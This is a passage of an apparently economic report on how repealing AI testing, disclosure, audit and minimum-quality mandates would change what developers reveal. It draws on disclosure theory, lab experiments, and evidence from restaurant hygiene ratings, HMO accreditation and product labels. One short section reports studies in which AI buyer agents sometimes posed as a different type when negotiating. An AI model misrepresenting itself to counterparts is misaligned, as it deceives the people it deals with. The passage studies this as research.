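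*Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains* (Wong, Yang and Zhukov, 2024) compares the effects of requiring a firm that investigates its suppliers to disclose its effort, its results, both or neither. If the firm starts out knowing nothing about its suppliers' behavior, the public learns most when neither disclosure is mandatory. If the firm already knows how its suppliers behave and lacks only proof, the public learns most when both are mandatory. A firm with good suppliers can then show its confidence by investigating thoroughly, because a firm with bad suppliers would risk exposure by doing the same.

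Frontier developers are probably closer to the informed firm, because they train their models and use them internally before release. A vendor that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model may know very little about the tool until it tests. Repeal could therefore reduce the information available about frontier models more than about these tools, and some small vendors might test more once they can withhold bad results.

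Private suspicion also affects who avoids a test. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, describe a homeowner who suspects there is water under the foundations. If she must pass on any surveyor's report, she may skip the survey so that buyers take her for an ordinary seller who never had one. Repeal would make her more willing to hire the surveyor, but she would then hide a bad report, and the buyer would not know to repair the damage. Bar-Gill and Porat also consider a duty to disclose after the contract is signed, which discourages investigation less than a duty to disclose before the sale and still informs the buyer of the defect.

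They point out that a buyer can undo a voluntary disclosure rule by asking, "Did you investigate and get bad news?" If the law requires a truthful answer, the question works like a mandate. A bank's purchasing questionnaire could affect an AI vendor the same way, including by making it reluctant to test.

### Whether more testing is better

In the first example, testing only changes prices, so society gains nothing from it. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) concluded that voluntary disclosure leads to too much investigation, and that sellers should have to disclose what they know. Polinsky and Shavell later found that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better.

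Shavell's model differs from Polinsky and Shavell's in how much of a test's value the seller can capture. Bar-Gill and Porat explain that Shavell's result requires a seller who has all the bargaining power and starts with the same information as the buyer. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, customers keep part of the benefit. When demand is linear, a firm that must disclose its results captures exactly half of a test's social value, so it tests too little. Letting firms hide bad results makes testing more profitable, which can offset this shortfall.

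AI developers probably capture even less of the benefit of testing, since hazard tests also benefit people who aren't their customers. But this does not make voluntary disclosure the better rule. Its advantage in Polinsky and Shavell's model is that more good news reaches buyers. When a test checks whether a model could help build a weapon, the bad news is usually what others need to act on.

Liability changes the result. If a firm must always compensate customers in full, customers have no reason to care about the risk, and Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same outcome. If customers can also reduce the harm by using the product carefully, the firm wants to publish even bad results, because it pays for the accidents. Like a warranty, liability fails for catastrophes that the developer could not pay for.

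Testing can also lead firms to improve their products. In an example by Golding (all figures here are multiplied by 64), average quality is 32, and a better production process would raise it to 48 at an extra cost of 1. A test costs 13 and gives a clear result three times out of four. A firm that improves its product and tests it can expect its price to rise by 12 but would pay 14, so it does neither. If the law requires the test, the firm has to pay the 13 anyway, so improving the product earns it 12 for an extra cost of 1. All firms then improve their products, and society gains 16 for a cost of 14.

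Golding's formulas also imply that firms here would stop testing after repeal. Even while all its rivals still test, a firm gains only about 5 from a test that costs 13. Once nobody tests, buyers cannot recognize the better process, so firms give that up too. Repeal would be right if the test cost 16, because the mandate would then cost slightly more than its benefits were worth.

Real testing duties are often narrow, which limits both their benefit and the loss from repealing them. Polinsky and Shavell mention that American mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test whether its smoke is toxic.

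### Removing a minimum standard

The effect of a minimum standard on better products depends on how firms compete. Suppose two firms sell products of different quality. Each buyer buys at most one, and buyers' willingness to pay for quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Developing a product of quality s costs s²/2, and producing more copies is free. The table gives the results for competition on price and on quantity, with the minimum standard set 50% above the quality that the lower-quality firm would choose without a standard. All figures are multiplied by 1,000, and the last three rows are per potential buyer.

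| | Price competition, with floor | Price competition, floor removed | Quantity competition, with floor | Quantity competition, floor removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of weaker product | 72 | 48 | 135 | 90 |
| Quality of better product | 258 | 253 | 254 | 252 |
| Price of better product | 100 | 108 | 108 | 114 |
| Buyers' gain | 50 | 43 | 45 | 40 |
| Both firms' profit | 22 | 26 | 15 | 22 |
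| Total | 72 | 69 | 60 | 62 |

Under price competition, the floor makes the two products more alike, and firms with similar products undercut each other. The better firm raises its quality to set its product apart, even though it already met the standard. In *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, Ronnen (1991) found that all consumers gain from such a floor. When the legislature removes it, the weaker firm cuts quality, the better firm can lower its own slightly, and both products cost more for the quality they offer.

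When firms choose quantities, they undercut each other less, so a floor does less to improve competition. It still forces the weaker firm to spend more on development and shifts some sales away from the better product. Valletti (2000) found in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* that a mild floor always lowers total welfare in this case. Removing the floor therefore raises total welfare, but in the example the firms receive the whole gain and buyers lose.

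The better firm's quality hardly changes in either half of the table. But *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* describes two firms whose products differ in style as well as quality, and there the better firm responds to a floor by lowering its quality. In that case, repeal would raise the better firm's quality and lower the other firm's.

These totals leave out harm to third parties, and counting it strengthens the case for a floor. Ronnen makes this point about safety products, and Lambertini and Tampieri (2011) show that a large enough environmental benefit justifies a binding floor even under quantity competition. Napel and Oldehaver (2011) argue in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* that a floor may also make collusion harder. AI developers that can change their prices overnight seem closer to price competition. But when chips are scarce,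 the computing capacity they have already bought limits their sales, as in quantity competition.

### What a paid certifier reveals

A buyer who cannot check a test may rely on a certifier, but the certifier also chooses what to reveal. The economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed in 1999 that a certifier without competitors may do best by revealing very little.

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the certifier publishes exact scores for a fee of 25, only sellers above 50 pay, because the disclosure threshold is twice the fee. The certifier then earns an average of 12.5 per seller in the market, the most it can earn from any fee. Now suppose it issues certificates without scores, and buyers assume that any uncertified product is worthless. Certified products sell for the average quality, 50, so every seller will pay almost 50 for a certificate. Buyers learn nothing about quality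 because every product is certified, yet the certifier earns almost four times as much as it did by publishing scores.

In Lizzeri's more general result, the certifier reveals only whether a product meets some minimal standard, but competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. *Test Design*, by DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, predicts that simple pass/fail tests will also dominate if sellers choose the test, and finds that a higher pass mark would serve society better.

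Who pays for certification may matter less than what the certificate must cover. Stahl and Strausz (2017) find that a market becomes more transparent when sellers pay for certification than when buyers do, because a seller's decision to pay signals quality. Under an audit mandate, the law can set the auditor's task, as Illinois does by requiring auditors to check whether the developer complied. After repeal, the auditor and its clients would set that task. Certificates could remain common while giving buyers less information, particularly if only one or two bodies can test the most capable models.

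There is also a case for repeal. A developer that must have an audit will buy even a useless one, but without the mandate it may pay only for a certificate that impresses customers. This argument holds only if customers can tell a demanding certificate from an easy one.

### When a mandate crowds out voluntary disclosure

Some mandates apply only to bad news, such as a duty to report incidents. Better sellers can become less willing to disclose under these mandates, because buyers think more highly of a seller that stays silent when bad news must be reported.

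In the earlier case, publishing is free, 10% of developers have no evidence, and the others publish only scores above 24. If the law now requires developers to publish any known score below 20, developers who know they scored that low can no longer stay silent, so buyers pay more for a silent developer's model. The threshold for voluntary disclosure rises to 37, and developers with scores between 24 and 37 stop publishing.

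Repeal reverses this. Among developers with evidence, the total share that publishes falls from 83% to 76% because the 20% with the worst scores stop publishing. The share that publishes voluntarily rises from 63% to 76%, which looks like a success for the market if total publication is ignored.

These thresholds come from *Enforcement and disclosure* (Franke and Simons, 2023), which also covers imperfect enforcement. In one version of the model, the risk of being caught rises with the distance below the legal limit, and the penalty equals the expected overpayment. In the example, developers below 10 then obey, those between 10 and 20 break the law, and the voluntary threshold is about 32. Repealing a weakly enforced duty therefore changes less than repealing a well-enforced one. In a numerical version, tighter enforcement results in fewer firms' values becoming public in the end, although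 prices become more accurate on average.

The model also suggests that firms just below the legal limit would lobby for repeal, since they want a lower limit. Silent firms above it want a higher one, because raising the limit would remove worse firms from their group. Some mediocre developers may therefore support a mandate that doesn't apply to them.

A mandate that crowds out voluntary disclosure can be useful when disclosure is expensive. Bertomeu, Vaysman and Xue (2021), in *Voluntary versus mandatory disclosure*, argue that an efficient mandate covers only bad news and replaces excessive voluntary disclosure of good news. Repeal would then bring back reports that cost more than they are worth. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, find that firms also disclose less good news when they risk litigation for hiding bad news. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when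 there are penalties for nondisclosure*, finds that a seller discloses less often if the penalty for withholding rises. One likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a product whose seller is silent.

A minimum standard reduces disclosure in the same way. If publishing costs 10 and the law bans products with quality below 30, only sellers above 50 publish, which is 71% of those still in the market. Without the ban, buyers have no guaranteed minimum quality, so sellers above 20 publish, which is 80% of the market.

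### Why a common format may have the opposite effect

A mandate can also make voluntary claims more valuable. Suppose two developers run different versions of a test for resistance to hijacking, and the choice of version can change a score by 20 points. A developer that scores 62 gains little by advertising its lead over a rival that scores 55, because the difference could come from the test. If a mandate requires both to use the same version, the lead is better evidence that the developer's system is more resistant, and the developer has a reason to publish further results that explain it.

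A standard form also shows buyers what is missing. If it lists ten tests and a developer fills in three, buyers can see the seven blanks. Suppose the form lowers buyers' estimate of the share of developers who lack evidence from half to a tenth. The disclosure threshold then falls from 41 to 24, and among developers with evidence, the share that publish it rises from 59% to 76%, even if the form is voluntary.

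After repeal, developers with good results would want to keep the reporting format, because it lets them prove their lead. A developer with one embarrassing result would rather change the format or leave that result out. The format is more likely to survive if large buyers or a standards body insist on it.

### Predictions by type of mandate

| Mandate removed | Predicted effect on supply | Main condition |
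|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose known results, with no duty to test | More testing, but developers hide bad results | Developers know little before they test |
| Duty to test | Cheap tests continue, expensive ones stop, and those in between can collapse | Cost of the test and how many rivals continue |
| Duty to test, while the duty to disclose results stays | Testing falls sharply | Developers have no other use for the results |
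| Duties to disclose both testing effort and results | Less information from developers that already know their risks, possibly more from those that do not | What developers know before they test |
| Minimum standard under price competition | The weaker product gets worse, the better one slightly worse, and buyers lose | Buyers can see quality |
| Minimum standard under quantity competition | The weaker product gets worse and the better one hardly changes; profits rise but buyers lose | Little harm to third parties |
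| Audit with a prescribed scope | Certificates may remain but reveal less | Few certifiers, and buyers who cannot compare certificates |
| Duty to disclose bad news | More voluntary reports from mediocre developers, but fewer reports in total | The old duty was well enforced |
| Common reporting format | Claims become harder to compare, and fewer developers publish | No large buyer or standards body keeps the format alive |

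## Laboratory experiments on how buyers read silence

The shortfall in voluntary disclosure depends partly on how many buyers assume a silent seller is average. Economists have measured this in laboratory experiments, where they can give every seller evidence that is free to publish and impossible to falsify. If sellers still hide their results under these conditions, the reason must be how people think about silence.

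### The basic game

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied a game between a seller and a buyer. A computer draws a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and shows it only to the seller. The number stands for quality. The seller either reveals it or sends nothing, and the buyer then guesses it. If q is the true number and g the guess, the players earn these points:

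Seller: 110 − 20(5 − g)^1.4

Buyer: 110 − 20|q − g|^1.4

The seller therefore always wants a high guess, while the buyer wants an accurate one. If both reason perfectly, the seller reveals any number above 1, and a buyer who sees nothing guesses 1.

Sellers revealed good numbers and hid bad ones. How much they hid depended strongly on how they expected buyers to react, and on average they predicted those reactions correctly. Many buyers trusted silent sellers too much unless they received repeated feedback.

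In *Naivety about hidden information*, Montero and Sheth (2019) repeated the version without feedback at the University of Nottingham, with two buyers for each seller. They added one version in which the buyers could chat before guessing and another that presented the number as a restaurant's hygiene rating. Each of the 303 participants played 30 rounds.

| Seller's number | Points if revealed | Revealed, basic version | Revealed, buyers can chat | Revealed, hygiene rating |
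|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −29 | 8% | 7% | 3% |
| 2 | 17 | 27% | 33% | 32% |
| 3 | 57 | 63% | 69% | 63% |
| 4 | 90 | 84% | 84% | 93% |
| 5 | 110 | 90% | 87% | 95% |

In the basic version, the hidden numbers averaged 1.96 and buyers guessed 2.26 on average. A buyer who ignored the silence would have guessed 3, so buyers made about 71% of the correction they should have made. Most buyers understood that silence was bad news but underestimated how bad.

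Sellers made mistakes too. Given how buyers guessed, a silent seller could expect to earn at most about 28 points. Revealing a 3 earned 57 points, yet sellers hid more than a third of their 3s. A company with a marketing department would probably make this mistake less often.

### Advice, context and feedback

Buyers used the chat in 44% of rounds, but their guesses hardly changed. The hygiene rating made no significant difference either, and buyers still overestimated the hidden ratings, guessing 2.19 when the average was 1.82. Buyers therefore seem unlikely to read silence better just because the undisclosed number is an AI safety score.

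Skill at reasoning mattered more. Montero and Sheth gave participants three short puzzles that test whether people stop to check an intuitive answer. Each correct answer was associated with a guess about 0.08 lower, so a buyer who solved all three would guess about 0.24 lower than one who solved none, which is most of the 0.30 by which buyers overestimated hidden numbers. The participants were students, and a bank's purchasing team may do better, particularly since it can ask the seller why a result is missing.

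Feedback also helps buyers guess more accurately. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, ran a similar game in Munich with numbers from 0 to 5 and told players the true number after each of 15 rounds. In one treatment, sellers could only reveal the exact number or stay silent. Between the first five rounds and the last five, buyers' average guess after silence fell from 1.9 to 1.35. Sellers responded by revealing more often, and the disclosure rate for a 2 rose from 21% to 67%. But buyers still guessed too high in the last rounds.

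Three older experiments, published between 1989 and 2003, support the optimists more strongly. Deversi and colleagues report that sellers in these experiments disclosed everything after enough repetition. But the experiments used auctions in which several buyers competed, so buyers' better reasoning about silence may not be the only explanation for the full disclosure.

AI buyers will get useful feedback on some properties but not on others. A company that buys a billing agent finds out within months how often it makes errors, but one that licenses a frontier model may never find out how much the model could have helped someone build a weapon. The games without feedback are therefore the better guide for hazard tests.

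Players in Nottingham and Munich also met a new, randomly chosen partner each round, so that nobody could build a reputation. These games therefore cannot show whether a developer that hides a bad result loses the trust of long-term customers.

### How much the misreading raises the threshold

Estimates from these results can replace the assumed share of naive buyers, n, in the earlier formula, T = 100n / (1 + n). If all other buyers read silence correctly, the average guess of 2.26 in the basic Nottingham game implies that n is 29%. The table converts all qualities to a scale from 0 to 100. For the two rows that cover only part of the Munich experiment, it assumes that each number came up equally often.

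| Experiment | True average of silent sellers | Buyers' average guess | Implied share of naive buyers | Disclosure threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montero and Sheth, basic version | 24 | 32 | 29% | 22 |
| Montero and Sheth, buyers can chat | 24 | 31 | 26% | 21 |
| Montero and Sheth, hygiene rating | 20 | 30 | 31% | 24 |
| Deversi and colleagues, all rounds | 25 | 33 | 32% | 24 |
| Deversi and colleagues, rounds 1–5 | 32 | 38 | 33% | 25 |
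| Deversi and colleagues, rounds 11–15 | 21 | 27 | 20% | 16 |

If buyers' misreading of silence were the only obstacle, the worst fifth to quarter of developers would stay silent. The rest would publish their scores, even mediocre ones, as the optimists predict.

The share of naive buyers depends on the definition. Deversi and colleagues class 43% of their buyers as naive because they include anyone who made the naive guess in at least 15% of the rounds where the seller had not revealed the exact number. Using that share would raise the threshold to 30.

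Sellers in both experiments disclosed only about half the time, less than the formula predicts. One reason is that some sellers hid good numbers by mistake. This made it reasonable for buyers to think better of silent sellers in general, which made hiding more attractive. Given buyers' actual guesses, a seller gained from disclosing only if its quality was above roughly 30. This figure may suit small vendors that misjudge their customers, but 22 is a better estimate for large developers.

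In these games, sellers get their evidence for free and buyers know that they have it. AI developers often have neither advantage. If publishing costs 10, the threshold follows from

T − 10 = 50n + (1 − n)(T/2), so T = (20 + 100n) / (1 + n)

With n at 29%, the threshold is 38. If a tenth of developers also have no test result, the threshold rises to about 44 and only half of all developers publish. The measured misreading is a modest obstacle alone, but it adds to the others. The games also don't measure what buyers would pay for a safer model, because the experimenters rewarded buyers only for accurate guesses.

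### Vague reports

A developer can hide a bad result by reporting it vaguely instead of staying silent. For example, it can say that its model resisted "more than 60%" of attacks when the true figure is 61%. In a second treatment, Deversi and colleagues let sellers report any range that contained the true number. Many sellers with a 2 said "between 2 and 5", and the most common message from sellers with a 3 or a 4 was also a range from their own number up to 5.

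A buyer who understands the incentive assumes the true number is at the bottom of the range, while a naive buyer assumes it is in the middle. On average, buyers guessed a quarter of the way up the range, but the true numbers were only 13% of the way up.

Sellers disclosed something 75% of the time when they could use ranges, but only about 52% when they had to be exact. Yet naive buyers guessed better under the exact rule, with an average error about 0.25 smaller on the scale from 0 to 5. The rule made no significant difference to sophisticated buyers. For all buyers together, the improvement was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded rounds in which sellers had played badly. That exclusion is defensible if companies make fewer such mistakes than laboratory subjects, but it weakens the evidence.

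If AI developers replace exact scores with ranges after repeal, the number of reports could stay high while buyers learn less from them. A legislature could repeal the duty to publish and still require any published score to be exact. The German product tester Stiftung Warentest similarly requires companies that advertise a grade such as "very good" to give the exact mark too. But Deversi and colleagues warn that such a rule, like a duty to disclose, may discourage sellers from gathering information.

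### Long technical reports

Other sellers disclose everything but make it hard to understand. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) required sellers to report a number from 1 to 10 truthfully but let them choose the length of the report. A seller with a 3 could send "3" or up to twenty positive and negative numbers that added up to 3. The buyer had 60 seconds to guess the number.

The 294 participants used long reports mainly for bad news. More than 72% of sellers whose number was 1 or 2 sent reports of at least fifteen numbers, while more than 72% of those whose number was 9 or 10 sent five or fewer. Long reports helped the sellers who used them this way, because buyers who received a report of the maximum length overestimated the seller's number by about 0.65 on average.

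After the last round, participants estimated that the average number behind the longest reports had been 2.5, when it was actually 3.6. During the game, however, they had guessed 4.2 when they saw such a report. They were too suspicious of long reports in general but trusted individual ones too much. Jin and colleagues attribute this partly to overconfidence, since a third of participants overestimated their score on an addition test. Sellers rarely hide a 7 in a long report, so a buyer who adds the numbers up to 7 has probably made a mistake.

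Players learned the true number after every round, but long reports kept misleading buyers until the end. Feedback had done more to correct buyers' misreading of silence. If the same is true of AI, buyers learn less than they appear to from a mandate that requires safety reports but does not limit their length or prescribe a summary, and they would lose less if it were repealed.

But a long system card is not itself a sign of bad results. In the laboratory, extra length served only to confuse buyers, whereas a real report needs details of the test settings so that other researchers can repeat the work. A short summary in a fixed format, with the details in an appendix, would serve both buyers and researchers.

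### When buyers cannot simply assume the worst

In the games above, every seller wants the buyer to guess high. *Communication with evidence in the lab* (Hagenbach and Perez, 2018) also covers games in which sellers want to pass for different types. It draws these incentives as a graph with an arrow from each type of seller to any type it would like to imitate. Sellers who had no reason to mislead disclosed fully, and the others were vague. Buyers did better when the arrows formed no loop.

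A loop could arise if developers of cautious AI models wanted their models to seem versatile, developers of versatile models wanted theirs to seem specialized, and developers of specialized models wanted theirs to seem cautious. Each type of developer would then have something to gain from being vague, so buyers could not tell from vagueness which type they were facing. This supports the earlier conclusion that voluntary disclosure should work best for properties that all buyers want.

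Buyers may also be able to check only part of what a seller claims. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) had sellers make claims about two features, of which buyers could verify at most one. Verification helped buyers, and they earned about the same whether they or the seller chose which feature to verify. This is mildly encouraging for voluntary audits in which the developer picks the topic, although an AI developer can choose from far more than two features.

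Buyers might also understand a missing disclosure better if they could see what else the seller had disclosed. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes an experiment based on this idea. The idea draws on evidence that people reason better when the way a problem is presented directs their attention to every relevant case.

### AI agents as buyers

Companies may increasingly leave purchasing to AI agents, which could compare hundreds of long reports. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), AI buyers with private information about their type bargained with AI sellers in a supply chain. The buyers truthfully revealed or hinted at their type about half the time and posed as the other type at most 4% of the time. A language model classified the messages to produce these figures, which the researchers call exploratory.

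*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tests AI buyers and sellers for honesty and credulity, with another language model as judge. But believing a false statement is a different mistake from misreading a missing one. An AI buyer could doubt every claim a seller makes and still assume that a seller with no published score is average. Researchers could test for this second mistake directly by having AI agents play the buyer in the game with numbers from 1 to 5 and comparing their guesses after silence with the students' 2.26.

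## Markets compared under voluntary and mandatory disclosure

Researchers can compare real markets with and without a mandate, or the same market before and after one begins. Restaurant hygiene ratings come closest to the laboratory games. A public inspector produces the rating, customers can check it, and the restaurant only has to decide whether to display it, which it can do for free.

### Hygiene stickers in England, Wales and Northern Ireland

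Local authorities in England, Wales and Northern Ireland inspect food businesses and rate them from 0 (urgent improvement necessary) to 5 (very good). Wales has required businesses to display the rating sticker since November 2013, and Northern Ireland since October 2016. In England display is voluntary, although anyone can look up a rating online.

In late 2025 the Food Standards Agency, which runs the scheme, sent mystery shoppers to 1,336 businesses. They saw a sticker at 95% of those in Wales, 92% in Northern Ireland and 70% in England. Display hardly varied with the rating in Wales and Northern Ireland, but in England businesses with lower ratings were much less likely to display them. The table compares the 2025 figures for England with an earlier survey reported in *Only a quarter of firms with low hygiene ratings display scores* (Food Safety News, 2020).

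| Rating | Displayed a sticker, earlier survey | Displayed a sticker, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Almost 75% | 81% |
| 4 | 45% | 51% |
| 3 | 31% | 29% |
| 0 to 2 | – | 18% |

The last figure comes from a separate audit of 413 low-rated businesses, and it overstates how many disclosed their current rating. Of the 71 that displayed a sticker, only one showed its current rating. Most of the others appeared to have left up a sticker from an earlier inspection. An AI developer could similarly leave an old model's test results on its website after releasing a new one.

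The share of English businesses displaying their food hygiene ratings rose from 55% in 2017 to 72% in 2024 without a mandate, which supports the view that voluntary disclosure can grow. But display did not increase among businesses rated 3. If unraveling were occurring, they would have started to display their ratings as more businesses rated 4 did. The 2025 audit covered only 37 English businesses rated 3, so it could have missed a small increase, but not a large one.

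Many businesses with good ratings also display no sticker. Of the 147 English businesses without a sticker in the main audit, about 58 had a rating of 5. The average rating was about 3.8 for businesses without a sticker and 4.8 for those with one. The gap is probably smaller in England as a whole, because the audit oversampled businesses with low ratings. Only 3% of English businesses have a rating of 2 or lower. Based on the agency's figures, this share works out to about 8% among businesses without a sticker and under 1% among those with one. A missing sticker is therefore a bad sign, but a customer who assumed the worst about every business without one would usually be wrong.

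Some businesses have mundane reasons for not displaying their ratings. In the agency's telephone survey, 26% of the English businesses that did not display a sticker said they had nowhere suitable to put it, and 18% said they had never received one. Businesses also overstate how much they disclose. In England, 86% said they displayed their rating, 16 percentage points more than the mystery shoppers found. Surveys that ask AI developers what they publish could overstate disclosure in the same way.

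In England, 86% of businesses said that mandatory display of food hygiene ratings would be a good thing. This is a counterexample to Hotz and Xiao's point that industries fight disclosure rules. Most of these businesses have the top rating of 5 and would lose nothing by displaying it.

### When the best sellers stay silent

Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced voluntary letter grades in October 2011. At the start of each routine inspection, the inspector asked the manager whether the county should post the resulting grade, from A to D, on its website. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) studied about 65,000 inspections up to March 2013.

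Managers agreed to be graded in 58% of cases, and this share fell slightly over the first 18 months. They agreed in 66% of inspections with an A result, 49% with a B, and 30% with a C or D. Of the restaurants that declined, 49% would have received an A. Managers had to decide before they knew the result, which may have deterred cautious ones. But the county published the list of violations either way, so a customer could work out a missing grade by clicking once more and counting the violations.

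The cleanest restaurants were less likely to disclose their grades than those that only just earned an A. Based on each restaurant's latest inspection, 60% of those with stronger As disclosed, compared with 67% of those with weaker As. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants were countersignaling, which means leaving out a good result to stand apart from sellers who need it. A restaurant can safely leave out its grade if it expects excellent reviews, but not if its reviews are mixed. Consistent with this, A restaurants with better records on the review site Yelp were less likely to disclose.

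The disclosure models predicted that only the worst sellers would stop reporting. In Maricopa and England, many of the silent sellers were good ones, so customers had reason to excuse silence, which made it safer for bad sellers to stay silent too. A well-known AI developer could have the same effect if it stopped publishing test results because customers already trusted it.

### When sellers must produce the evidence

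Hygiene schemes are evidence only about disclosure, because the government does the testing and checking. American health maintenance organizations (HMOs), insurers that restrict patients' access to doctors and treatment, had to pay for much of their evidence themselves. From 1991 they could apply for accreditation by the National Committee for Quality Assurance, an independent body with origins in the industry. *Competition and disclosure incentives* (Jin, 2005) follows the HMOs until 1998.

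Applying for accreditation cost an HMO $10,000, and preparing for the review cost another $20,000 to $90,000. The number of HMOs seeking or holding accreditation rose from 16 in 1991 to 228 in 1996 and then leveled off. In 1998 it was 235 of 647, or 36%. These HMOs had 69% of HMO patients, so on average they were about four times as large as the others. Whether voluntary accreditation mostly succeeded therefore depends on whether one counts patients or insurers. The same ambiguity could arise in AI if a few large developers publish evaluations and hundreds of small vendors don't.

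HMOs could also publish standardized data on their care, such as breast cancer screening rates. The committee charged no fee, but only 24% to 32% of HMOs took part each year from 1996 to 1998. Disclosure still had a cost, because HMOs had to collect the data from their doctors.

HMOs that published their data scored significantly better on average, on both quality of care and patient surveys, than those that did not, according to *Study questions whether competition among HMOs will inherently improve care quality*, a summary of work by Scanlon, Swaminathan, Chernew and colleagues (2005). But Jung argues in *Incentives for voluntary disclosure of quality information in HMO markets* that an insurer may withhold even good results because they would attract sick people, who are expensive to cover.

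HMOs with more competitors were less likely to disclose, as Levin and colleagues' theory predicted. Jin found that with each additional competitor, an HMO was about 10% less likely to apply for its first accreditation at any given time. Counties with many HMOs were more likely to have at least one accredited insurer, but less likely to have only accredited ones. One HMO could stand out by getting accredited, and its rivals then gained less by following. Jin warns that this is a correlation, since accredited HMOs may have preferred to expand into areas with few competitors.

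Even the 36% may be higher than buyers' preferences alone would support. Some states accepted accreditation as the outside review they required for a license. Some large employers, including Xerox, required or requested accreditation from the HMOs they contracted with.

### What happens when silent sellers have to disclose

If buyers already knew how bad a seller's product was when the seller didn't disclose its quality, forcing the seller to disclose would not change its sales. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, tested this by comparing salad dressing labels and supermarket scanner data from before and after a 1990 US law made nutrition labels mandatory on most foods. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label, while most of the fattier ones did not. The fat content of the unlabeled dressings varied widely, and Mathios found that the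 fattiest lost significant sales once they had to carry a label.

Shoppers had therefore underestimated how much fat was in the fattiest dressings. They may have misread the lack of a label, like the buyers in the laboratory. But shoppers who correctly assumed that an unlabeled dressing had the average fat content of all unlabeled dressings would also have underestimated the fattiest ones. Either way, the makers of the fattiest dressings gained from not labeling them and would have a reason to drop the label if the law allowed it.

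German sellers of inefficient houses also benefited from withholding information. Since May 2014, sellers have had to state a house's energy use per square meter in advertisements. Gerster reports in *The mandate to disclose energy performance lowers house prices* that sellers of inefficient houses had typically left the figure out. After the law took effect, the asking prices of inefficient houses fell, while those of efficient houses did not change.

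In *The Power of Mandatory Quality Disclosure*, Frondel, Gerster and Vance (2020) found the largest cuts in asking prices among owners who disclosed only because they had to. Asking prices can differ from what buyers pay, but the replication files by Gerster and colleagues (2019) also include sale prices for houses in Berlin.

Los Angeles has the best evidence on whether sellers earn more from good results under a mandate. The county began issuing hygiene grade cards in January 1998, after a television report used hidden cameras in restaurant kitchens. Some cities required restaurants to display the cards immediately. Others made display voluntary, and most of these switched to a mandate within the year. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used this difference in timing to compare voluntary and mandatory display in a sample of 13,544 restaurants. They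 used hospital records to estimate the effect on illness.

| Change after grade cards | Mandatory display | Voluntary display |
|---|---|---|
| Hygiene score, out of 100 | +4.4 points | +3.3 points |
| Revenue of restaurants with an A | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Revenue of restaurants with a B | +0.7% | Not significantly different from an A |
| Revenue of restaurants with a C | −1% | Not significantly different from an A |
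| Hospital admissions for foodborne illness | −20% | −13% |

Voluntary display of restaurant hygiene grades produced about three quarters of the improvement in hygiene scores that mandatory display did, and two thirds of the fall in hospital admissions. This is the strongest result for the optimists in any of these markets. But Jin and Leslie warn that restaurants in the voluntary cities may have cleaned up because they expected a mandate soon. Inspectors also seem to have rounded some scores of 89 up to 90, the lowest score that earns an A, although this happened under both regimes.

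When display was mandatory, restaurants with an A gained revenue and those with a C lost it. When display was voluntary, Jin and Leslie detected no difference in revenue between grades. They suggest that news reports had stressed the mandate, so customers in voluntary cities assumed that a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection. Dye's model describes the same problem. A mandate can therefore help high-quality sellers attract more customers or charge higher prices, and repealing it could reduce their income as well as the information available to buyers.

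### Why repeal may not reverse a mandate's effects

Some places have ended mandates for company audits and origin labels, and those cases are more direct evidence about repeal. Markets that have had a mandate differ from those that never had one, so the voluntary disclosure rates above may be too low or too high as a forecast of disclosure after repeal.

Habit could keep disclosure high for a while after a mandate ends. Suppose Maricopa County had required every restaurant to disclose and then made disclosure voluntary. In the county's data, 81% of restaurants that disclosed at one inspection also disclosed at the next, as did 29% of those that hadn't disclosed. At these rates, the share disclosing would fall from 100% to 81% after one inspection, 71% after two and 63% after four, which would take two years because the county inspects twice a year. It would eventually settle at about 60%.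 The fall could be much faster, because lasting differences between restaurants explain 72% of the variation in their choices, and restaurants that never wanted to disclose would probably stop at the first opportunity.

Staff and data systems may also outlast a mandate. Over 90% of accredited HMOs renewed their accreditation, probably in part because they had already built the systems they needed. An AI developer that has hired a testing team and automated its evaluations can likewise produce its next report more cheaply than its first. But the HMOs had chosen accreditation, so firms that tested only because of a mandate would probably be less likely to continue.

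A reporting format's design partly determines whether buyers use it and so help it survive repeal. Damen and van Kempen (2023), in *Mandatory energy efficiency disclosure policies and house prices*, found that a compulsory energy score introduced in Flanders, Belgium, in 2008 did not change how strongly house prices reflected efficiency, but new labels in 2019 did. Jin also reports that patients responded to HMOs' overall ratings but not to detailed measures. A simple grade that purchasing departments already use would therefore give AI developers more reason to keep reporting after repeal than long technical tables would.

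A disclosure mandate does not necessarily lead businesses to disclose where it does not apply. The laws in Wales and Northern Ireland that require food businesses to display their hygiene ratings cover premises but not websites. Years after the laws took effect, the Food Standards Agency found ratings on 8% of food businesses' own websites in Wales and 2% in Northern Ireland, compared with 9% in England, where display is voluntary. Among businesses that took orders online, 29% displayed their rating in Wales, compared with 16% in England and only 4% in Northern Ireland. Similarly, if an AI mandate covers only the largest models, developers may not extend the same tests to their smaller ones.

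Voluntary disclosure before a mandate may also be higher than it would be after repeal. Sellers who expect a law may disclose early to prepare for it, as the Los Angeles restaurants perhaps did, or to persuade legislators that it is unnecessary. Repeal weakens both motives unless sellers expect the mandate to return.

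## Company reports and audits after the requirement was lifted

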